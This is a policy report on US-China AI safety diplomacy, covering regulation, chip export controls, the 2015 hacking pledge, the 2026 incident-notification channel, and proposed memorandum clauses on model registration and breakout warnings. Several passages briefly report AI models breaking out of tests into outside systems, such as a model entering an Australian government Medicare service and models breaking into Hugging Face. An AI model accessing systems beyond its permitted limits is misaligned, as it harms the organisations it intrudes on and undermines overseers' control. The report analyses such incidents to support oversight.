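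However, developers who distill an American model want its abilities and have no need to reproduce its refusals, its monitoring or its limits on who can use it, so American rules do not carry over to the copy. Companies can reduce copying without an agreement with Beijing. They can block suspicious accounts, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China, Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf.

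### Accidents and the pressure to relax

Safeguards adopted by only one country still protect both from accidents. In the payoff table, the first country to adopt them reduces the total risk from 20% to 12%. The other country benefits without doing anything, which is frustrating for the first but doesn't justify leaving the risk at 20%.

The 2026 incidents make this argument stronger for the United States than for China, because American safeguards would address most of the known problem. An American test could also harm a Chinese company, as the Mythos 5 package might have.

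A subtler danger is that fear of the rival stops a government from making rules or persuades it to relax them. Anthropic warned in May that a close race could make governments reluctant to act. Trump and Johnson's remarks in September fit that warning, and VandeHei and Allen note that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Congress had bills to consider, including the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. According to Noahpinion, it would require companies to report confidentially to the Commerce Department on the risks of models they use only internally, and to report incidents within 72 hours.

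Competition with China is not the only reason Washington has held back from strict regulation of frontier AI. Sacks also objects to the cost for start-ups, and told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Congress has also failed to regulate technology companies on matters that had little to do with China. Illinois adopted a frontier AI law in 2026, and New York finished amending its own, although Chinese models were only months behind American ones. Competition with China seems to obstruct strict federal rules without preventing modest state ones, probably because the argument is stronger in Washington, where politicians answer for national security.

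### Which country is more regulated

The United States and China are each stricter than the other about different things. This contradicts the assumption in Trump's argument that American rules would bind American companies while Chinese companies remained free.

| Risk | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or politically sensitive output | Tests and filing before public launch | No comparable filing |
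| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Guidance, but no specific test | Published risk assessments under state law; voluntary federal cyber tests |
| Breakout | Guidance | Partial response plans and some incident reports under state law |
| Internal use of frontier models | Outside the register | Confidential summaries to California |
| Transfer of technology abroad | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Controls on advanced chips; brief controls on two models |

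China clearly regulates chatbot launches more heavily than the United States does, but the United States now has more binding law on the dangers that the frontier proposals address. Most of that law requires disclosure rather than any particular safeguard.

According to Anthropic, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Some may have run tests without publishing the results.

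Asymmetric regulation is therefore already normal, and neither country's industry has collapsed. A Chinese official could make Trump's argument in reverse, complaining that American chatbots reach the public without waiting for a regulator. Both complaints would have some merit. But the existing rules are light compared with Amodei's plan, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a compulsory wait between models.

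### Keeping the lead through chip controls

The main alternative to an agreement is for the United States to get so far ahead of China that American developers can be careful without losing their lead. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra called access to these "the single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

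Anthropic argues that the best models need enormous computing power and that companies in the United States and allied countries make the best chips. In its view, if the United States closed the loopholes in its export controls and curbed distillation, it might have a lead over China of 12 to 24 months by 2028. American developers would then feel less pressure to release models before testing them properly, and American diplomats could negotiate over safety from a stronger position. A study cited in Anthropic's paper estimates that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

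Some good evidence supports the argument. Executives at leading Chinese labs say a chip shortage holds them back. Better methods can make up for some of the shortage, but Anthropic argues that finding them also takes computing power. Yet Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average despite years of controls. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes and copying. That explanation is plausible, but it means the plan depends on the government enforcing the rules much better than it has so far.

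The Cairo Review sets out the critics' answer that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting exports of critical minerals, and obstructed work on common safety rules, which cannot be global without China. The most serious warning concerns Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to use those chips to gain a decisive advantage, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. Either country might also think about attacking the other's data centres.

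The claim about cooperation now looks too strong, because the two governments agreed on the incident channel in September 2026 while chip controls were still in place. The warning about Taiwan is speculative, but a war there would be so destructive that even a small increase in its probability matters.

The formula from the 2013 race model illustrates part of this disagreement. With enmity at 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. But if chip controls doubled both the lead and enmity, which would rise to 1, the safety level would stay at 0.4. Supporters of the controls focus on the lead, while critics focus on enmity. Nobody has measured either well enough to say which effect is larger.

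Critics also question Anthropic's motives. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai examines the commercial interests behind the company's policy positions. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheap Chinese ones, so it would gain from tighter controls. It has also turned away Chinese-owned customers, which presumably costs it revenue. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its figures, but its argument could still be right.

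A larger lead also improves safety only if developers use it to be careful. In the 2013 model, the leader is careful because it fears a disaster and has only one competitor. American companies also compete with each other, and Trump wants to keep the lead without slowing down. Chip controls would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. The controls could give the United States time for stricter safeguards, but it would still need domestic rules, or unusual restraint from its companies, to use that time.

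Amodei wants to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American lead is large. Beijing may disagree, because an agreement that slowed frontier development but left the controls in place would help keep China behind. It could reasonably ask for access to chips in return for signing, which Amodei's plan rules out.

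## What the two governments have agreed since 2015

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have held several rounds of talks on AI and published a few short political statements. The statements cover human control of nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue on AI, and an incident channel through which each government is to warn the other of serious AI incidents. None of the statements is a treaty, and the public texts do not define a serious incident or name the officials who would handle a warning. The nearest precedent is a 2015 pledge not to hack for commercial gain, which was more detailed, but within three years the United States accused China of breaking it.

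### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Xi and Barack Obama announced in Washington that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". According to the White House's fact sheet on the visit, the pledge covered trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only when the theft was meant to give companies or industries a competitive advantage. It did not prohibit spying for military or political purposes. That summer, American officials had suspected Chinese hackers of stealing government personnel records on about 22 million people, which the pledge would not have prohibited.

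Like the AI agreement of September 2026, the pledge came out of a state visit by Xi, and each government published its own account of the results. The pledge had no legal force and no penalties, but the two governments also agreed on measures to support it. They promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, and agreed on a hotline for problems with those requests. They also created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year, and named the departments that would take part. The dialogue first met on 1 December 2015, less than ten weeks after the summit, and had met three times by the end of 2016.

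The best-known measurement of what happened next is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), for which the American security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were working from China or in the interests of the Chinese state. The number of networks they were breaking into fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

FireEye found that the fall in break-ins had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. In May 2014 the Justice Department had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and in the weeks before the summit American officials signalled that they were preparing sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over their hackers. Any of these could have reduced the number of break-ins without a pledge.

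The count also left out any break-ins that nobody had detected. The figures would have looked much the same whether China had shown restraint or had replaced many clumsy hackers with a few skilful ones. FireEye described the remaining threat as more focused, and saw 13 groups still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. The pledge may well have helped for a while, but nobody can say by how much.

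In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese commercial hacking was continuing. The finding was part of the investigation that led to Trump's first tariffs on Chinese technology, and the Trade Representative repeated it in November. Also in November, Rob Joyce of the NSA said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two members of a hacking group called APT10, which it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a campaign against more than 45 technology companies. American officials called this a violation of the pledge, and Beijing denied the accusations. The pledge had no procedure for settling such a dispute, so Washington relied on tariffs and indictments.

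An AI agreement would be harder to monitor in one respect. The victims in 2015 were companies that could find intruders in their own networks and call in a firm like FireEye. If a model broke out of a test inside a Chinese company and Beijing kept quiet, there might be no American victim to notice it.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, then at the National Security Council, who later testified before the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with a State Department colleague. A senior foreign ministry official led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. In separate summaries, the Americans said they had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main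 forum for AI governance.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, traces it to the Geneva talks, although the two sides did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

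The Lima statement is the clearest commitment in the record, because both governments published it and it specifies a decision that people must control, whether to use nuclear weapons. It was also easy to make, since neither government is known to have wanted a computer to decide on nuclear war, and the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise about their own weapons in 2022. The statement does not define "control", which leaves a lot of room for AI in early warning and military advice. A president who had two minutes to approve a strike recommended by an AI system would arguably still be in control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing wants the two countries to add more detailed rules, but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

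### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had had a "constructive exchange" on AI and would establish an intergovernmental dialogue on it, but did not describe the agenda. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has led the American side on AI since then. He counted coming talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit, along with those on trade and investment, according to aisafetychina. The AI talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists.

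Bessent's aim would immediately have raised the question of China's open-weight models. The Chinese announcement did not mention it. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had spoken more generally of checking the brakes before setting off. The Chinese experts who published their views that week were also cautious. Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua scholar, thought a sweeping framework was "unrealistic" and preferred narrow topics where both countries clearly share a risk. Fudan University's AI governance centre was fairly positive and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for bilateral talks. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' reactions, describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

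Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, which meant by about mid-July. On 24 July a Chinese spokesman said only that Beijing was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Sina. On 7 September the news agency AFP asked the foreign ministry to confirm that talks were coming within weeks. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, replied that the two sides were in contact on AI, according to ifeng. The talks took place two weeks later, at least two months behind Bessent's schedule.

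### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice premier for economic policy, in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mentioned AI but gave no specifics. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries Xinhua's account, describes the AI talks as part of economic and trade consultations.

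National security and foreign policy officials led the 2024 talks, whereas in 2026 the officials negotiating tariffs and soybeans have also negotiated AI. This gives AI regular attention from officials who are close to both presidents. But the Treasury does not test models or investigate hacking, so Bessent would need other departments to help him interpret a Chinese warning. Using the same negotiators also means that progress or setbacks on trade can affect the AI talks.

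After Xi's visit ended on 25 September, each government published its own list of results. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh item.

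| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such agreement; "AI" throughout |

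The two lists have the same substance, and both governments say they agreed to the channel. The difference in terms looks deliberate, because both lists describe the wider relationship as one based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", so the negotiators could agree on wording when they wanted to. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but most researchers use it to mean a system far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist. A Chinese lawyer could therefore argue that an "SI incident" is much rarer than an "AI incident". Nobody seems to be arguing this now, but a memorandum would need one term with one definition.

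Both texts also call the November meeting the "next" exchange, which suggests that both governments count the New York talks as the first.

Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some analysts thought the smaller steps mattered. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two presidents. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said other countries might copy the notification mechanism, as they did with the 2015 pledge. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed a similar rule within two months of that pledge.

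On 28 September a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The reporter said that China had long supported a broad, multilateral approach, while the United States wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties, and that the new mechanism looked more like the American idea. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that he also said China was ready to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue and other channels. Beijing apparently regards the bilateral dialogue as an addition to its work at the UN.

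### What would count as an incident

Each of the September texts has one sentence on the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using it or what notice each side would give. Almost two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) still found no public information on who would staff the channel, what was reportable or what either side should do after a warning.

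In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could affect national security. By November, the description was that each country would promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. The second version makes it clearer who has to send the warning, but it excludes some events that the first would cover. For example, if Chinese hackers stole the weights of an American model, the theft would affect American national security, but Washington probably would not want to report it to Beijing.

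A recent case shows why the threshold for reporting matters. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident seems to meet any test based on borders, because an American model entered a foreign government's system. But no Chinese organisation was involved and the known harm was slight. The September texts support either reporting the incident or not, so an official who wanted to build trust with Beijing would probably report it, and one who worried about embarrassing an American company would not.

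Open-weight models make the duty to warn harder to apply. On 20 November Bessent said people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. If someone in a third country downloads a Chinese model and attacks an American hospital with it, the incident involves one of China's models, but Beijing may know nothing about it. In that case the useful message would go from the victim's government to the developer's.

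A breakout could also look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, either country could misread a technical event as a hostile act. A separate agreement between the two militaries might help. Xinhua reports that they will conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Military officers would be among the first to respond if a government thought it was under attack, so for some breakouts, communication between the militaries could matter more than the AI channel.

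Even a well-staffed line can fail if one side does not answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined. Neither September text on AI obliges a government to reply when the other contacts it.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

A week after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, although he had just approved the dialogue. The two positions are in tension but not quite contradictory, because Trump mainly objects to anything that would slow American companies down, and a warning line does not do that. China also gave little detail about the dialogue. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked when it would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn, Mao told the reporter to ask the responsible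 Chinese authorities but did not name them.

Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue so far on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The dialogue began at Trump's direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), and was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Bessent expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

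The remark about testing before release is the closest either government has come to the subject of safeguards, but it is still an American expectation. EconoTimes points out that China's public summary did not list testing or human authority as topics. Xie, who spoke at the same dinner, called for more cooperation in trade, technology and culture, according to ifeng's *Bessent: US to Consult China on "Superintelligence" in Shenzhen* (2026), which mentions no specific commitment on AI from Xie.

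Bessent's stated aims have also changed. His May goal of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors does not appear in the September texts or in reports of the November speech. Beijing may have refused to discuss limits on open models, or the Americans may have decided to start with something easier. The dialogue no longer has a published aim that would require China's open-weight developers to change what they do.

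The United States complicated the days before the leaders' next meeting by tightening restrictions on advanced chips and signing a declaration on AI with nine other countries. Asked on 16 November whether the declaration would affect the meeting, Mao objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" and to drawing ideological lines in AI, Yicai reports. China had recently founded its own international AI organisation, so both governments were gathering partners while they negotiated.

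Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a very friendly meeting, in which Trump assured Xi that they would never have a problem while both were in charge. Trump has also spoken of "minimum guardrails" in an interview with NBC, a softer position than in September, when he was reluctant to add any new guardrails. The phrase does not commit either country to a particular measure.

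The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes the agreement in three ways:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

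These rules differ in what they would allow. Suppose a commander launches a swarm of drones, which then choose their own targets. The third rule would allow this, because a human was involved in starting the operation. The first would not, because the drones are making military decisions without human involvement. Under the second, it depends on whether the strikes count as major. All three rules cover more than the Lima statement, which concerns only nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "control", because someone who watches a screen and presses a button is involved.

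Bessent is this report's only source for the agreement. His account warrants some caution because in September the White House also announced an agreement to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text did not include that agreement. A matching statement from Beijing would show which of the three rules China accepts. Without one, the Lima statement remains the firmer commitment on military AI, even though it is narrower and a different American president made it.

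### The November session and the Miami summit

It is not clear whether the dialogue met in November as both governments had promised. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that they had not announced a date, and no account of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. Officials may have met quietly. They may also count the Shenzhen summit as the session, since Bessent had said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue. If they do, the session was probably brief, because the leaders had an hour for everything, including Iran, tariffs and farm exports.

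The cybercrime dialogue that followed the 2015 pledge had met in Washington by early December of that year and agreed on guidelines for requests for help. The AI dialogue has now had the same amount of time since its summit, but it has no published participants, agenda or results. Secrecy may account for some of the difference. But the 2015 negotiators had settled who would attend before the leaders made their announcement, whereas in October China's foreign ministry would not say who was responsible for the AI dialogue.

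Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami. AsiaOne reports that they will probably decide there on cuts to import duties and the future of the tariff truce. The truce expires less than a month later, on 10 January 2027, so trade may well take up most of the meeting. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami. The leaders could still name contact points for the channel, which would take very little effort and could be done without settling the harder question of what counts as an incident.

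### How the agreements compare with the proposal

Neither government's September text contains any of the proposal's three duties on developers, and Bessent did not describe them as part of the dialogue in November.

| Part of the proposal | What the governments have agreed or discussed |
|---|---|
| Registration of frontier models | No commitment |
| Disclosure of safeguards | No commitment; the US expects an exchange of testing practices |
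| Breakout plans | No duty on developers; a channel for warnings between governments |
| Introduction by both countries together | A dialogue and channel open to both, with no rules to introduce |

Exchanging testing practices falls well short of disclosure. The United States could explain how it tests for hacking ability without identifying the models it has tested or sharing the results. Even that could be difficult, because its cyber benchmark is classified. China could explain its national standard, which is already public. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information and warns that distrust could slow even this.

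The incident channel covers only the last step of a breakout plan, which is telling other governments. The longest delays in the 2026 incidents came before anyone outside the company knew, so the channel would not have shortened them. It would be far more useful if each country also required its developers to monitor their tests and report breakouts promptly.

Those who favour small steps can fairly answer that the governments have to start somewhere, and that in early May 2026 they had no official talks on AI. An agreement on registration would also require much more of both sides than anything they have discussed so far. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants the two countries to exchange incident reports and evaluation methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. Cai's view is not official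 policy, but it suggests that Beijing would be more open to a register it designed and ran itself than to a copy of an American one.

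## What a memorandum could contain

Neither government has published a draft memorandum on frontier AI, but researchers in both countries have suggested parts of one. Most want the governments to compare testing methods and warn each other of incidents. None of the six leading proposals would have the governments exchange lists of their frontier models. The notification duty for large models in the European Union's AI Act could serve as a template.

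### What the published proposals include

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, make the most limited proposal. Technical experts from both governments would regularly compare how they test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, or make errors that could cause a disaster in critical infrastructure. They might also contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Neither side would offer concessions. The proposal follows the example of the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons for that policy, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

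MacCarthy and Schonander exclude chip controls, which they consider a separate matter, and Chinese access to American models, which Washington would not accept. They would discuss how to secure open models but not how to restrict them, because Beijing would suspect an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. They also think it is too early for the "crisis management mechanism" that Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggests. Triolo wants the governments to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. The governments would also need to agree on how to respond if each line were crossed, which is probably harder than agreeing on the line itself.

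McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a deal on mutual constraints is out of reach for now because China would not comply and nobody could verify compliance, although Brookings quotes him as if he wanted such a deal from the present talks. He would first tighten chip controls until the American lead grew from about eight months to 18 or 24 months. Beijing might then fear the consequences of cheating and accept limits in return for "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Until then he would allow only a narrow dialogue on safety, which leaves both countries with little protection from each other's accidents for as long as the strategy takes.

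The most ambitious near-term agenda is the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), written before the September talks. It proposes an "AI red phone", a working group on testing and on slowing development, a joint statement by the presidents, and the publication of both countries' research on keeping models under control. It also proposes a shared definition of "genuine security threat". The phrase comes from a post in which China's state broadcaster asked Washington to distinguish such threats from technological competition. In September the two governments agreed to what is in effect the phone line and to a further meeting, but not to a definition.

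Xiao (2026) gives the fullest list among Chinese authors in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She suggests emergency contact points between agencies, protected categories of critical infrastructure, a voluntary "negative list" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and a joint technical group to work on testing and incident reporting. She does not propose limits on development, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wants a narrow scope, so that AI security does not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange.

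The Asia Society roadmap is more of a forecast. It predicts a process of at least one to two years, in which expert bodies compare evaluations under the supervision of political officials, and the governments add narrow measures on risks they both recognise.

| Proposal | Comparing tests | Incident warnings | Limits on AI | Exchange of registers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Yes | Perhaps, in urgent cases | Only after trust grows | No |
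| Triolo | Not specified | Crisis mechanism | Red lines on five subjects | No |
| McGuire | Safety dialogue only | Not specified | Later, from a larger US lead | No |
| Center for American Progress | Yes | "AI red phone" | Talks on slowing development | No |
| Xiao | Yes | Emergency contact points | Voluntary list for cyber activities | No |
| Asia Society | Yes | Not specified | Narrow measures, starting with cyber and biological risks | No |

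Former negotiators are pessimistic even about modest topics. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI safety talks to rate the chance of progress on 12 subjects. The former officials gave only two a better than even chance: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly everything. The sample is tiny and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but the former officials have seen many such talks fail.

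Sheehan recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country acts for its own reasons and treats a binding agreement as a bonus. The two countries could still introduce registration and breakout plans together. Each government could state what it will require of its own developers and from what date, without making its promise conditional on the other's. Neither country would lose much if the other was late. A first memorandum should probably leave out a compulsory wait between models, which would need a real bargain.

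Such a memorandum might have six clauses, covering the subjects below. The deadlines are illustrative.

### Which models it covers

The first clause could cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the American state laws. It could also cover any model below that threshold that its own government finds capable of carrying out serious cyberattacks, giving expert help with weapons or evading human control. This list combines dangers named by Brookings and Sheehan. The clause should include models that companies use only internally, since most of the serious breakouts of 2026 happened before release or in tests.

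Each government would judge its own models and could leave out an embarrassing one. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* raises a second problem, that AI has no equivalent of tonnage, which the Washington Naval Treaty used to limit warships in 1922. A model's parameter count is a poor measure of what it can do. The lack of a good measure is a serious problem for a treaty that limits models, because a bad one could give one side an advantage. It matters less for a list, where a bad measure would usually lead to a missing or unnecessary entry.

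The clause would almost certainly exclude military and intelligence models. McGuire doubts that both countries would willingly give up any military use of AI other than in the decision to use nuclear weapons. The exclusion would omit some dangerous systems, but insisting on including them would probably end the talks.

### What each side registers, and with whom

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities". The law presumes a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer has two weeks to give notice after the model meets the test or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can often notify the Commission before training ends.

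The notice must contain information showing that the model meets the test. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can disagree. The Commission can also designate a model that its developer has not reported. It publishes a list of designated models while protecting trade secrets. The developer of a designated model has further duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, but this is registration rather than licensing because the developer does not need the Commission's permission to release the model.

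The EU rule is a convenient template because it already applies to American and Chinese companies that put such models on the European market, and because neither government would have to copy the other's form. But the rule may not cover models that a company uses only internally, so a US-China clause would have to include them explicitly.

Under that clause, developers would notify their own government on the EU's timetable. Chinese companies would notify the CAC, which already runs a register, and American companies the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which already evaluates models under voluntary agreements. Each government would then send the other a short notice before a model's release, or within a month of its first internal use. The notice would name the developer and the model, state which criterion the model met and whether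 its weights would be open, and give an emergency contact.

A Cold War agreement shows how little such a notice needs to contain. In the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or sea. The notice gave the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile would come down. Neither country had to describe the missile's design or ask for permission, because the purpose was to prevent the other side from mistaking a test for an attack. China and Russia made a similar agreement in 2009 and extended it in 2020. However, a training run is much harder to detect than a missile launch, so a failure to give notice would be harder to catch under an AI agreement.

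American companies and security officials would object most strongly to notices about unreleased models. Beijing would learn from a notice which models were coming and which companies' servers were worth breaking into. The 2013 race model also suggests that learning a rival is close behind can encourage recklessness. The clause should therefore leave out capability scores, the amount of computing power and the location of the servers. If companies still refused, the governments could start with released models and report only the number of internal ones.

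Even a notice with little detail would have some value. If Chinese officials traced an intrusion to an American model, they would know whom to ask, and the American government would already have a current list of models and contacts. However, the United States could not fully carry out this clause without new federal rules or the companies' consent.

### Which safeguards it describes

Each government could give the other a yearly account of how its developers test for the dangers in the first clause, who checks their work, and how they monitor models during internal use. It could also summarise the required parts of its developers' breakout plans. The idea draws on the exchange of methods that Brookings and Sheehan favour. An article from the Carnegie Endowment compares such tests to crash tests for cars, but notes that AI tests are still immature and mostly unstandardised, and that models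 keep changing after release. Both countries could therefore learn from comparing their testing methods.

Tests of whether AI models could help someone acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are a promising place to start. Neither government wants terrorists to have these weapons, and Kimmel's respondents rated the subject highly for value and feasibility combined. According to the Asia Society, the US National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. It also helped Anthropic develop software that detects dangerous nuclear requests and is sharing the method with other developers through an industry group. Cyber tests would be more awkward to discuss, because each country accuses the other of hacking it.

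Some safety methods also make a model more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to share those that improve safety far more than capability, such as a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. Nobody can measure safety that precisely, but comparing the two effects is a sensible way to decide which techniques to withhold.

A government could describe excellent safeguards that its developers do not use. Sheehan replies that technical discussion often reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, even if it cannot prove that anyone will act. Such discussion is useful evidence of what officials understand, but weaker evidence of what companies do.

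Open-weight models need additional safeguards because anyone can alter them. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes requiring model-hosting sites and cloud companies to check that foreign open models have passed American safety certification. China could set up its own scheme or rely on the American one. Mandatory certification is a form of licensing, so it goes beyond the memorandum. The requirement would also do little about copies on servers outside American jurisdiction, but the US could adopt it without China's consent.

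### What triggers a breakout warning, and how fast

The 1963 hotline is the natural model for this clause. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The following June, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a direct teleprinter link. Each promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The memorandum did not specify what they should discuss. Operators sent test messages every hour to catch faults before the next crisis.

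A line for AI incidents also has to be fast. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, says the existing phone line between the two defence ministries requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

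The proposals differ on what should trigger a warning. Elmgren and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose warnings for events that endanger life or property and require "an urgent large-scale response". In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a hotline for serious incidents that threaten either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). Xiao's list is broader and includes unexpected behaviour by frontier models. A high threshold would probably have excluded the Hugging Face break-in, but a low one could lead to many trivial reports.

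Two levels of warning would avoid much of this problem. A government would send an urgent warning within an hour of learning of a breakout if the model was still active outside its limits and could reach the other country, or if the event might look like an attack. It would report any other breakout into an outside organisation's systems within 30 days. The Hugging Face break-in and the Mythos 5 software package would both have required only a 30-day report, because the intrusions had ended before the developers recognised them.

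The receiving government would acknowledge an urgent warning within an hour, even if it had nothing else to say. Either side could also warn the other about a third country's model. Lawfare gives the example of China learning that such a model is accumulating money on stock markets and trying to enter critical infrastructure.

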